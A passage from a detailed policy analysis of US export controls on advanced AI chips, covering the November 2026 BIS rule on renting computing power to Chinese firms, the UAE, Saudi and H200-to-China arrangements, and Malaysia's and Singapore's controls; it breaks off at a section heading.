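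The duty still applies when the chips are built into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts, but a company that knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said what will happen to an operator that applies in time but doesn't receive a licence, or which factors officials will weigh. An operator must therefore either drop a large customer early or wait for a decision that could block its next delivery of chips.

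### The exclusion for recommender systems

The requirement does not apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks videos on a social network or suggests products in an online shop. BIS excluded these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Legal 500 expects some social media and e-commerce companies to benefit. The exclusion applies only if BIS receives a submission identifying the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks performed.

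The definition is narrow. A system does not qualify if its designers or users also use it to generate text, images, video, software or other new content. That could exclude a shop whose recommendation software also writes product descriptions.

It is harder to check that a customer keeps to the permitted use. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and the submission describes only what the parties expect. An operator might see the difference in its usage data, but research on recognising AI training suggests that this is less certain if the customer tries to hide it.

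The BIS rule also contradicts itself, as Katten noticed. Its introduction allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires them to get a licence, but the regulation itself excludes such systems. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's second main part applies to chips based on their destination, regardless of who will use them. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

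When deciding on an application, BIS will consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Thai company's chances therefore depend partly on what Thai officials do, which gives it a reason to lobby its government for better controls.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could help BIS build the inventory that its inspectors often lack, but they do not have to include serial numbers, which an inspector would need to match a particular chip to a particular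 sale.

The exemption covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive 10,000 chips under it, but still needs a licence under section 744.24 if the data centre will provide more computing power than the threshold to a Chinese company.

If this requirement had existed in 2024, an American official would have had to approve Company-1's purchases in the Super Micro case, as long as Company-1 was in one of the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Smugglers might now look for buyers with an American headquarters. The shell company in the Texas case was American, and a company like it could claim the exemption for its own data centre abroad. BIS would at least learn the company's name and the size of its orders from the monthly report.

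BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face a temporary ban on receiving exports or be added to the Entity List.

Import restrictions would be unusually harsh because they could hurt industries that have nothing to do with chips. For example, a Malaysian furniture maker might lose American customers because Malaysian customs officers missed some servers. This threat gives recipient governments a strong reason to act, but they have not agreed to any of these duties. BIS's summary of the rule also sets no standard for deciding when a country has tolerated evasion.

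### Whether BIS can control a service

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the Act clearly supports every part of the new rule, because BIS appears to be regulating both the export of chips and a service that foreign companies provide.

BIS presents the rule as a "logical extension" of controls that already require a licence to export chips for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. It also wrote section 744.24 as a hardware control, with the rental as the end use that triggers it. The strength of this argument depends on what has happened to the chips.

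BIS's authority is clearest for new shipments, because the supplier is exporting a physical item. BIS has long required licences for exports based on how the recipient will use them, and a server bound for a data centre that will serve a Chinese AI company is such an export.

BIS's argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad when the operator takes on a new customer, because nobody ships anything. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which has included a change of end use since 2016. But in its older advice on cloud computing, BIS reasoned that a provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, and the operator sends the new customer none of these either.

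The 90-day requirement has the most doubtful legal basis of any part of the rule. An operator that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips has not shipped anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale observe that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS may not need to prove its legal authority, since it can refuse to license the operator's next order of chips, and few operators would want to give up future supplies to keep one customer.

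BIS weakened its own position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question by letting it regulate foreigners' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the EAR. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors of the Senate version.

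The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Opponents can now argue that the rule has made the bill unnecessary, while lawyers for a data centre could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to issue the rule. BIS could answer that the bill was meant to remove doubt about a power it already had, or to give it broader powers than this rule uses. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues against the bill on the grounds that limits on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States too.

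### The claim that an older rule already covered some rentals

BIS also gave a new interpretation of a 2023 rule. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now maintains that this phrase has always covered chips sent to someone else if such an entity buys them, directly or indirectly, or rents more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

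On this reading the two controls overlap but catch different rentals. Suppose a Dutch data centre rents H100s to one Chinese company:

- If the site has 10,000 chips and the company rents 700, neither control applies.
- If it rents 800 of the 10,000, the new control applies. The older one doesn't, because the company is using only 8% of the site.
- If the site has only 1,000 chips and the company rents 600, the rental is below the new threshold, but the company is the main user and the older control applies.

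Nvidia seems to have used a similar test shortly before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. If that share is measured in computing power, an operator could follow the instruction and still exceed the new threshold at any site with more than about 1,550 H100s.

BIS can argue from the wording that "for" a company is broader than "to" a company, and someone who builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant could fairly be said to buy the chips for that tenant. But the 2023 rule did not mention rentals, and BIS had twice advised that computing capacity was outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review suggests that BIS is presenting a new requirement as one that has existed for years.

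BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 does not settle the matter. In it, BIS (2026) confirmed the 2023 licence requirement but also assured bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activity, as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR. An operator with a Chinese tenant could have taken this as permission to carry on. BIS can reply that the assurance never covered anyone who was already breaking the rule.

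If a company that acted on the older advice reports itself, it admits to breaking a rule that it may not have broken. If it stays silent, it risks a penalty should BIS's reading prevail. The clearest way to avoid this would have been to apply the 50% test only to chips shipped after November 2026, but that would not have covered existing data centres, which may be the ones BIS most wanted to reach.

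### Splitting rentals and renting in the United States

A covered company can stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected providers. Ten data centres could each rent it 700 H100s, 7,000 in total, without any of them needing a licence. Avellar and Grunewald propose making providers pool their records, but the rule does not require this.

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly over a fast network, so splitting them into ten separate clusters would make training slower and harder to manage. If the customer joined the clusters into a single system, they might also count as linked data centres, although the operators might not know about the link. A finished model is much easier to run on separate clusters, because each can hold its own copy and serve a share of the users. The threshold should therefore hinder large training runs more than everyday use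 of AI.

A simpler way around the rule is to rent in the United States. As National Law Review points out, the rule covers chips that have been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, which excludes those in an American data centre. Section 744.24 would stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt without a licence, but not in Virginia. This gap may be less dangerous because American investigators can obtain records much more easily in Virginia. It is still odd in a rule about access to American computing power, and the Remote Access Security Act could allow BIS to close it.

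### The cost to data centres in allied countries

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a data centre in Warsaw would have needed an exemption, a licence or VEU status to get its chips. Under the new rule, it can buy any number without a licence, as long as it doesn't serve covered companies above the threshold. That threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed under its small-order exception. The two figures are often compared, but the comparison is misleading because the older one limited what a buyer could receive, while the new one limits only what it can rent to certain customers.

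For most operators, the rule will therefore mainly mean paperwork. Katten recommends that they screen the owners of their customers, ask what customers will use the chips for, and track how much computing power each corporate group receives. It also recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or drop a customer. The firm gives similar advice to banks that lend to data centres, since a borrower that loses access to new chips may have trouble repaying.

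An operator with no Chinese customers still has to prove that it has none before a cautious supplier will ship. A big cloud company probably already has staff who do such checks. For a small one, tracing the owners behind every reseller could cost more than the business is worth, so it may turn away customers with any Chinese connection, including some the rule allows it to serve. BIS could reduce this cost by exempting data centres whose entire capacity is below the threshold, or by publishing a standard form for the supplier to collect.

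### Reactions up to December 2026

In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale took the announcement as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS must now decide on licences under a rule it may not have wanted.

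John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of having done too little to keep advanced chips from China. Both wanted tighter controls, so there is little pressure from either to loosen the rule.

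China objected on 17 November. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern dealings between Chinese companies and third countries, the state-run Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from an understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the same newspaper's *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the warning came days before the two presidents were due to meet.

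By early December, law firms were advising clients to prepare for enforcement and to send BIS their objections. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. That leaves the agency 29 days to change the rule before the deadline for existing data centres.

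## Chip sales on negotiated terms: the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China

The November 2026 rule applies one test to data centres everywhere, but by then the Trump administration had negotiated separate terms for some of its most sensitive buyers. It signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025 and approved chip sales to companies there and in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The two Gulf states promised large investments in the United States and took American companies as partners. In December 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could sell an older chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. It approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

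### Microsoft's deal with G42

G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, accepted its first major conditions from a supplier, Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. Smith said Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

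A board seat gave Microsoft a much closer view of its customer than a chip supplier usually has. But Microsoft, which could enforce the deal, had just invested $1.5 billion in the customer, so proving a breach would have lowered the value of its own stake. Damages paid to Microsoft would also not recover technology that had reached China.

### The 2025 agreements and the first licences

The May 2025 framework was an agreement between the two governments. A White House summary said the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The summary also said the UAE would align its national security rules with those of the United States and protect American technology against diversion. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE had since reaffirmed its promise to match investment.

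Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with Washington in November 2025, when its crown prince raised the kingdom's promised investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each country could buy up to 35,000 chips, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them.

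The department measured the limit in GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At a TPP of 54,000 each, 35,000 of them equal about 119,000 H100s, more than twice the ordinary three-year cap for a whole country under the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration had replaced a published limit with a larger one whose terms were not public.

American companies run or help to build much of the infrastructure in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Stargate UAE, a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, has OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain and xAI announced plans for a large shared data centre. The US government made its preference for American involvement explicit in November 2026, when it approved 300,000 chips for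 Qatar. The Wall Street Journal reported that up to 200,000 would go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to QAI, the state-owned AI company.

An American operator is easier for US authorities to supervise. The host country gets the buildings and some of the business, but much less control over who uses the chips.

### Licence-free chips for named companies in the UAE

In July 2026 the UAE obtained far better terms than Saudi Arabia. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the list of the closest U.S. export-control partners. BIS cited military cooperation (including Operation Epic Fury in the war against Iran), more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls.

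For most controlled goods, membership of A:5 makes trade easier. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips, but exempted three sets of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

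Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers each applicant's compliance record, its ability to follow the rules, and American security and foreign policy interests.

BIS set no limit on how many chips the exempt recipients could buy. It also did not require them to report their stock, name their customers or admit inspectors, as validated end users had to. The Commerce Department had attached security and reporting requirements to the licences of November 2025, but those requirements do not cover chips exported without a licence. Any continuing duty on G42 for its newer chips would have to come from the general export rules, the framework between the governments, or a contract. BIS included a column for G42's and Core42's addresses to help exporters identify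 them, but it contains only the word "reserved".

Washington's clearest remaining leverage is the expiry date. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 had not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they would have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself gives only the date, and lets BIS change it by notice. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the clause baffled American export-control experts. G42 could register in a US state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board, but BIS has not explained which of these would be enough.

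Registering in Delaware might change little about who ran the data centres, while selling a majority stake would move control to the United States. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale, according to a Bloomberg report that EnterpriseAM cites. But June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek an extension than to restructure the company. G42 would not discuss its plans, but pointed to its American shareholders and partnerships.

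### The UAE in the November 2026 rule

The November rule also requires a licence for AI chips sent to the UAE, unless the transaction involves only pre-approved entities. BIS had kept a similar requirement in July, although Holland & Knight list this one as new. The July requirement was formally part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS continued to enforce for the UAE. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement, it needed a separate one to keep requiring licences for the UAE.

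The UAE exemption is narrower than the one for Malaysia and the other four countries on the November list. In those five countries, any company with an American headquarters or parent can avoid the destination licence by reporting its transactions, whereas in the UAE, BIS must have approved the company by name. A small American cloud company could therefore find it easier to import chips into Malaysia than into Abu Dhabi, even though BIS treats the UAE as the closer partner.

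BIS stated in July that pre-approval did not override the EAR's controls on particular end uses and end users, which include the November control on renting out computing power. G42 can receive chips without a destination licence, but its supplier would still need a licence if it knew that G42 would rent Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold.

### What an H200 buyer in China had to promise

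BIS published much more detailed conditions for China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under which officials may approve an application but are not obliged to.

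A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, which often limits its speed when it runs a large model. The H200 qualifies easily, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second and a TPP about a quarter below the limit. The MI325X only just qualifies, and Nvidia's newer B200 does not because its TPP is far too high.

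The exporter must certify several things about its American supply and its Chinese customer:

| Condition | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| American supply | Sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US users |
| Volume | Total computing power exported to China and Macau is at most 50% of what US customers have received in the same product |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed each shipment's specifications |
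| Prohibited uses | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no remote access for barred parties |
| Security | The recipient's physical protection and customer checks |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China and seven other places |
| Trained models | A cloud provider will not pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |

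The volume limit counts all the product's shipments since it went on sale in the United States. If American customers have received two million H200s, Nvidia can ship up to a million to China. The limit is therefore generous for a chip that has been on sale for some time. Nvidia would have to sell many more of a newer chip in the United States before it could ship as many to China.

The laboratory must not have a stake in the sale or be under Chinese control. It tests a sample from each batch, so it can catch a chip that is faster than the exporter claimed. It has no role once the chips leave the United States, so it cannot show who uses them.

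The testing requirement also has a fiscal effect, and perhaps a fiscal purpose. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the requirement brings the chips into the United States before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that tariffs rose in parallel on chips within the same performance limits. The government could then collect its 25% as the chips came in, which avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

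The condition on trained models interferes most with the recipient's business. Alibaba, a cloud provider, has published many open-weight models. Read literally, the condition means Alibaba would need BIS's permission to publish a model trained on its H200s, since anyone could download the weights. BIS could see that Alibaba had published a model, but would have trouble proving which chips Alibaba had used to train it. If Alibaba instead gave the weights privately to one customer, BIS might never find out.

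BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it thought appropriate. The rule does not require regular stock reports after delivery or give BIS a specific right to enter the data centre. Most of the certifications come from the exporter, which has to rely on its customer for the facts about security and remote users.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for H200s going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and Macau. Tencent could therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shenzhen but would probably be refused for one in Jakarta. This is an odd result if BIS wants to monitor how the chips are used, because Indonesian officials would probably help its inspectors more than Chinese officials would.

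### Beijing's response

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The number of licensed buyers was nevertheless growing (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries after Beijing issued its own import licences, again case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

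By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so storing the chips there does not in itself suggest diversion.

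Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments. Its licensed sales to China of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, had totalled $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

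The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200. If Kessler was right that hardly any chips had arrived by mid-July, most of the stock must have come later. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China, since American policy still allowed the sales. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

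### Leverage and visibility

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Kessler defended the H200 policy in January by arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers keep building on Nvidia's chips and software, they will find it harder to switch, and Washington will be able to use the threat of withholding those products later.

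BIS also learns from licensed sales who is buying and how many chips they want, which a smuggler's customers don't disclose. BIS went further in the January rule and asked for the names of remote users, ten months before it wrote its general rule on renting.

The leverage this creates depends on whether the buyer's government wants the next shipment. The UAE does, and its most important AI company has an approval that expires in April. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American chips, so a threat to stop supplying H200s would only speed up what it is already trying to do. Chinese companies may still fear losing access, but they can't import chips without their government's consent.

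Enforcement in China is difficult but not impossible, since Beijing allows BIS some end-use checks. A check can confirm that an H200 is in the right building, but it is much less likely to reveal that a company has used the chip to train a model for the army or has given an army contractor access over the internet.

Security conditions are less effective in China than in the UAE. Guards and network protections at a data centre in Abu Dhabi are meant to keep American technology away from Chinese intelligence, and the operator can share that aim. A Chinese operator, however, is governed by the state whose use of the technology the US government fears most. Stronger security at a data centre in Shenzhen may stop thieves, but it will not keep out officials with the legal power to demand entry.

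### Private terms and review by Congress

Case-by-case bargaining lets Washington fit the terms to the buyer, but it makes favours hard to distinguish from policy. In the July rule on the UAE, BIS says it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, for chips and servers bound for the UAE. BIS gave no separate reason for choosing MGX and attached no public conditions.

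MGX had used USD1, a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. The payment does not prove that MGX bought the promise, and the UAE's military help could also explain the generous treatment. But published criteria, like those for validated end users, would have let outsiders check whether MGX met the same standard as other applicants.

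There are also doubts about the review of sales to China. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Faster decisions can still be careful, but an application that includes a large cloud company's customer list takes time to check, and case-by-case review protects very little if officials cannot take that time.

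The AI OVERWATCH Act, modelled on the review of foreign arms sales, would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it by a large majority the next month.

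A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the White House wanted. The notice might matter more than the power to block a sale, because lawmakers would learn the terms before the chips left and the administration would have to defend them. However, the bill is aimed at adversaries and would not have covered the promise to MGX. Extending it to every large sale to a partner would make it harder to keep terms secret, but would also slow sales that few people oppose.

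### Why the Gulf states accepted more

Each buyer faced a different choice:

| Buyer | What it offered or accepted | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Matching investment, American operators, separation from Chinese equipment at G42, an expiry date for G42 | 35,000 chips in 2025, then licence-free access for named recipients |
| Saudi Arabia | Investment pledge, unpublished security and reporting terms | 35,000 chips in 2025, with licences still needed for more |
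| Chinese companies | Customer checks, disclosure of remote users, limits on use and on trained models | Permission for ten buyers, but few chips on the mainland |

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, but no domestic supplier that could replace Nvidia. EnterpriseAM notes that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals, so switching to them would not avoid Washington's terms. Chinese companies can use domestic chips, even if these are slower or in short supply. Their government is willing to accept some of these drawbacks now to build up its own industry.

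The Gulf states also have close security ties to the United States. The UAE has American military bases and security commitments, which became more valuable during the war with Iran. In March, strikes damaged two Amazon data-centre sites in the country. Chips are therefore one part of a relationship that also includes the UAE's defence. China, by contrast, has no such ties, and accepting American supervision of its data centres would mean giving information to its main military rival.

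The rewards also differed, with the UAE able to get Nvidia's newest chips and China offered a model two generations behind the Rubin family. Some in the Gulf see the present dependence as temporary. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the region was "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty", partly by building and investing in data centres in the United States. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. Those investments give the UAE some influence in America but also put more Emirati assets within reach of American law.

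Chinese companies also had less reason to press for the H200 because, until November 2026, they could often rent newer chips abroad without Chinese customs approval and with less US scrutiny. If the new rule blocks much of that rental, they will have more reason to ask their government to release the H200s in Hong Kong.

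## Malaysia and Singapore: controls written by the recipient countries

Malaysia and Singapore have used their own laws against diversion, whereas the UAE negotiated its obligations with Washington. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for advanced AI chips that leave the country. Singapore is prosecuting companies and executives accused of lying to server makers about who would use the servers. Neither government enforces US export controls as such. Both countries are among the five for which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

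### Malaysia's permit for outgoing chips

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced the permit on 14 July 2025, after reports that Washington planned to stop Nvidia's chips from reaching China through countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*, 2025). MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), described the permit as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while officials considered a permanent listing for the chips.

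The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls arms and goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Act requires a permit for every export of an item on an official list. AI chips were not on that list, so the ministry relied on section 12, a "catch-all" clause for unlisted items. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) and its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* set out the procedure:

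1. The exporter checks whether the chip meets the directive's limits. A TPP of 4,800 is enough, and an H100 has more than three times that.
2. At least 30 days before the chips leave, the exporter sends the ministry a form naming the end user, the intended use and the final destination.
3. The ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit. An application for one must include the re-export licence from the country of origin.

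The procedure covers exports, transhipments and goods in transit, including those in free-trade zones, and applies to freight forwarders as well as owners. A company that needs a US licence cannot complete the last step of its Malaysian application without one.

An individual who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.8 million), which is less than 1% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 in the Super Micro case. The threat of prison probably matters more than the fine. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) had set ten years and RM10 million as the minimum penalties for such an offence. An amendment turned the minimums into maximums, and a ministry presentation, *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* (2017), listed a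 possible increase in foreign investment among the amendment's benefits.

It is less clear which exports the rule covers. The announcement refers to "all exports", and the guideline tells anyone with a qualifying chip to send in the form. But the directive requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips will help develop weapons of mass destruction, or will go to people involved in such work. A company sending servers to an online shop in Shenzhen could argue that it had no such suspicion. The ministry could reply that section 12 also applies when officials have informed an exporter that an item "may be used" for weapons, and that the directive counts as informing every exporter. Adding the chips to the official list would settle the question, because every export would then need a permit regardless of what the exporter suspected.

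### Enforcement and the planned disclosure law

The ministry's statements of November 2026 mention site visits and customs checks, but no prosecution under the permit rule. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them. He said the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The review suggests that the permit rule does not clearly cover every export. Six days later Johari said he had not yet seen documents showing that any tenant had traded the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

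He was also doubtful about acting against Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day his ministry announced the customs checks on the company and said that importing AI chips requires no permit (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

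Malaysia therefore has a rule for chips going out but no complete record of chips coming in, which an inspector would need for comparison. The law that Johari announced on 12 November would help with this. It would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Officials could then work out how many chips should be on site:

expected stock = declared imports − permitted exports

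If a company had declared 5,000 chips and held permits to export 1,000, an inspector would expect to find 4,000, minus any that had failed or moved to another site. The declared total would omit chips that arrived before the law took effect unless operators had to declare existing stock.

The electricity figures are a weaker check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that nobody can work out the number of chips in a building from its power use, because models differ and chips seldom run at their rated power. At full load, 7 megawatts would supply 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each or 7,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each, excluding cooling and other equipment. Very low readings could still reveal a site with few working chips. Malaysia also plans to bill operators for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, which would make it more expensive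 to maintain a data centre that exists mainly on paper.

Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or admit inspectors. The disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls, and the Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Existing data centres must obtain US licences for large Chinese customers by February 2027, so Malaysia may not have the law in time to identify them.

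### Singapore's policy on foreign export controls

Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reported that he still expected companies to take such controls into account, and that he said Singapore would investigate any that used deception to evade them.

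Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows multilateral controls, including those of the UN Security Council, and Singapore Customs applies the same policy. Singapore Customs works with foreign agencies, including American ones, and assists their investigations when it considers this appropriate, but it does not treat every breach of a US rule as an offence in Singapore. This approach is practical for a trading hub because its companies deal with many governments whose rules may conflict.

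Singapore's customs officers also never see most of the chips that companies buy through the country. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, but Tan said that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. A customs check would miss a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, but Singapore police can still investigate a Singapore company that made a false statement to the server's manufacturer.

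### The prosecution over false end users

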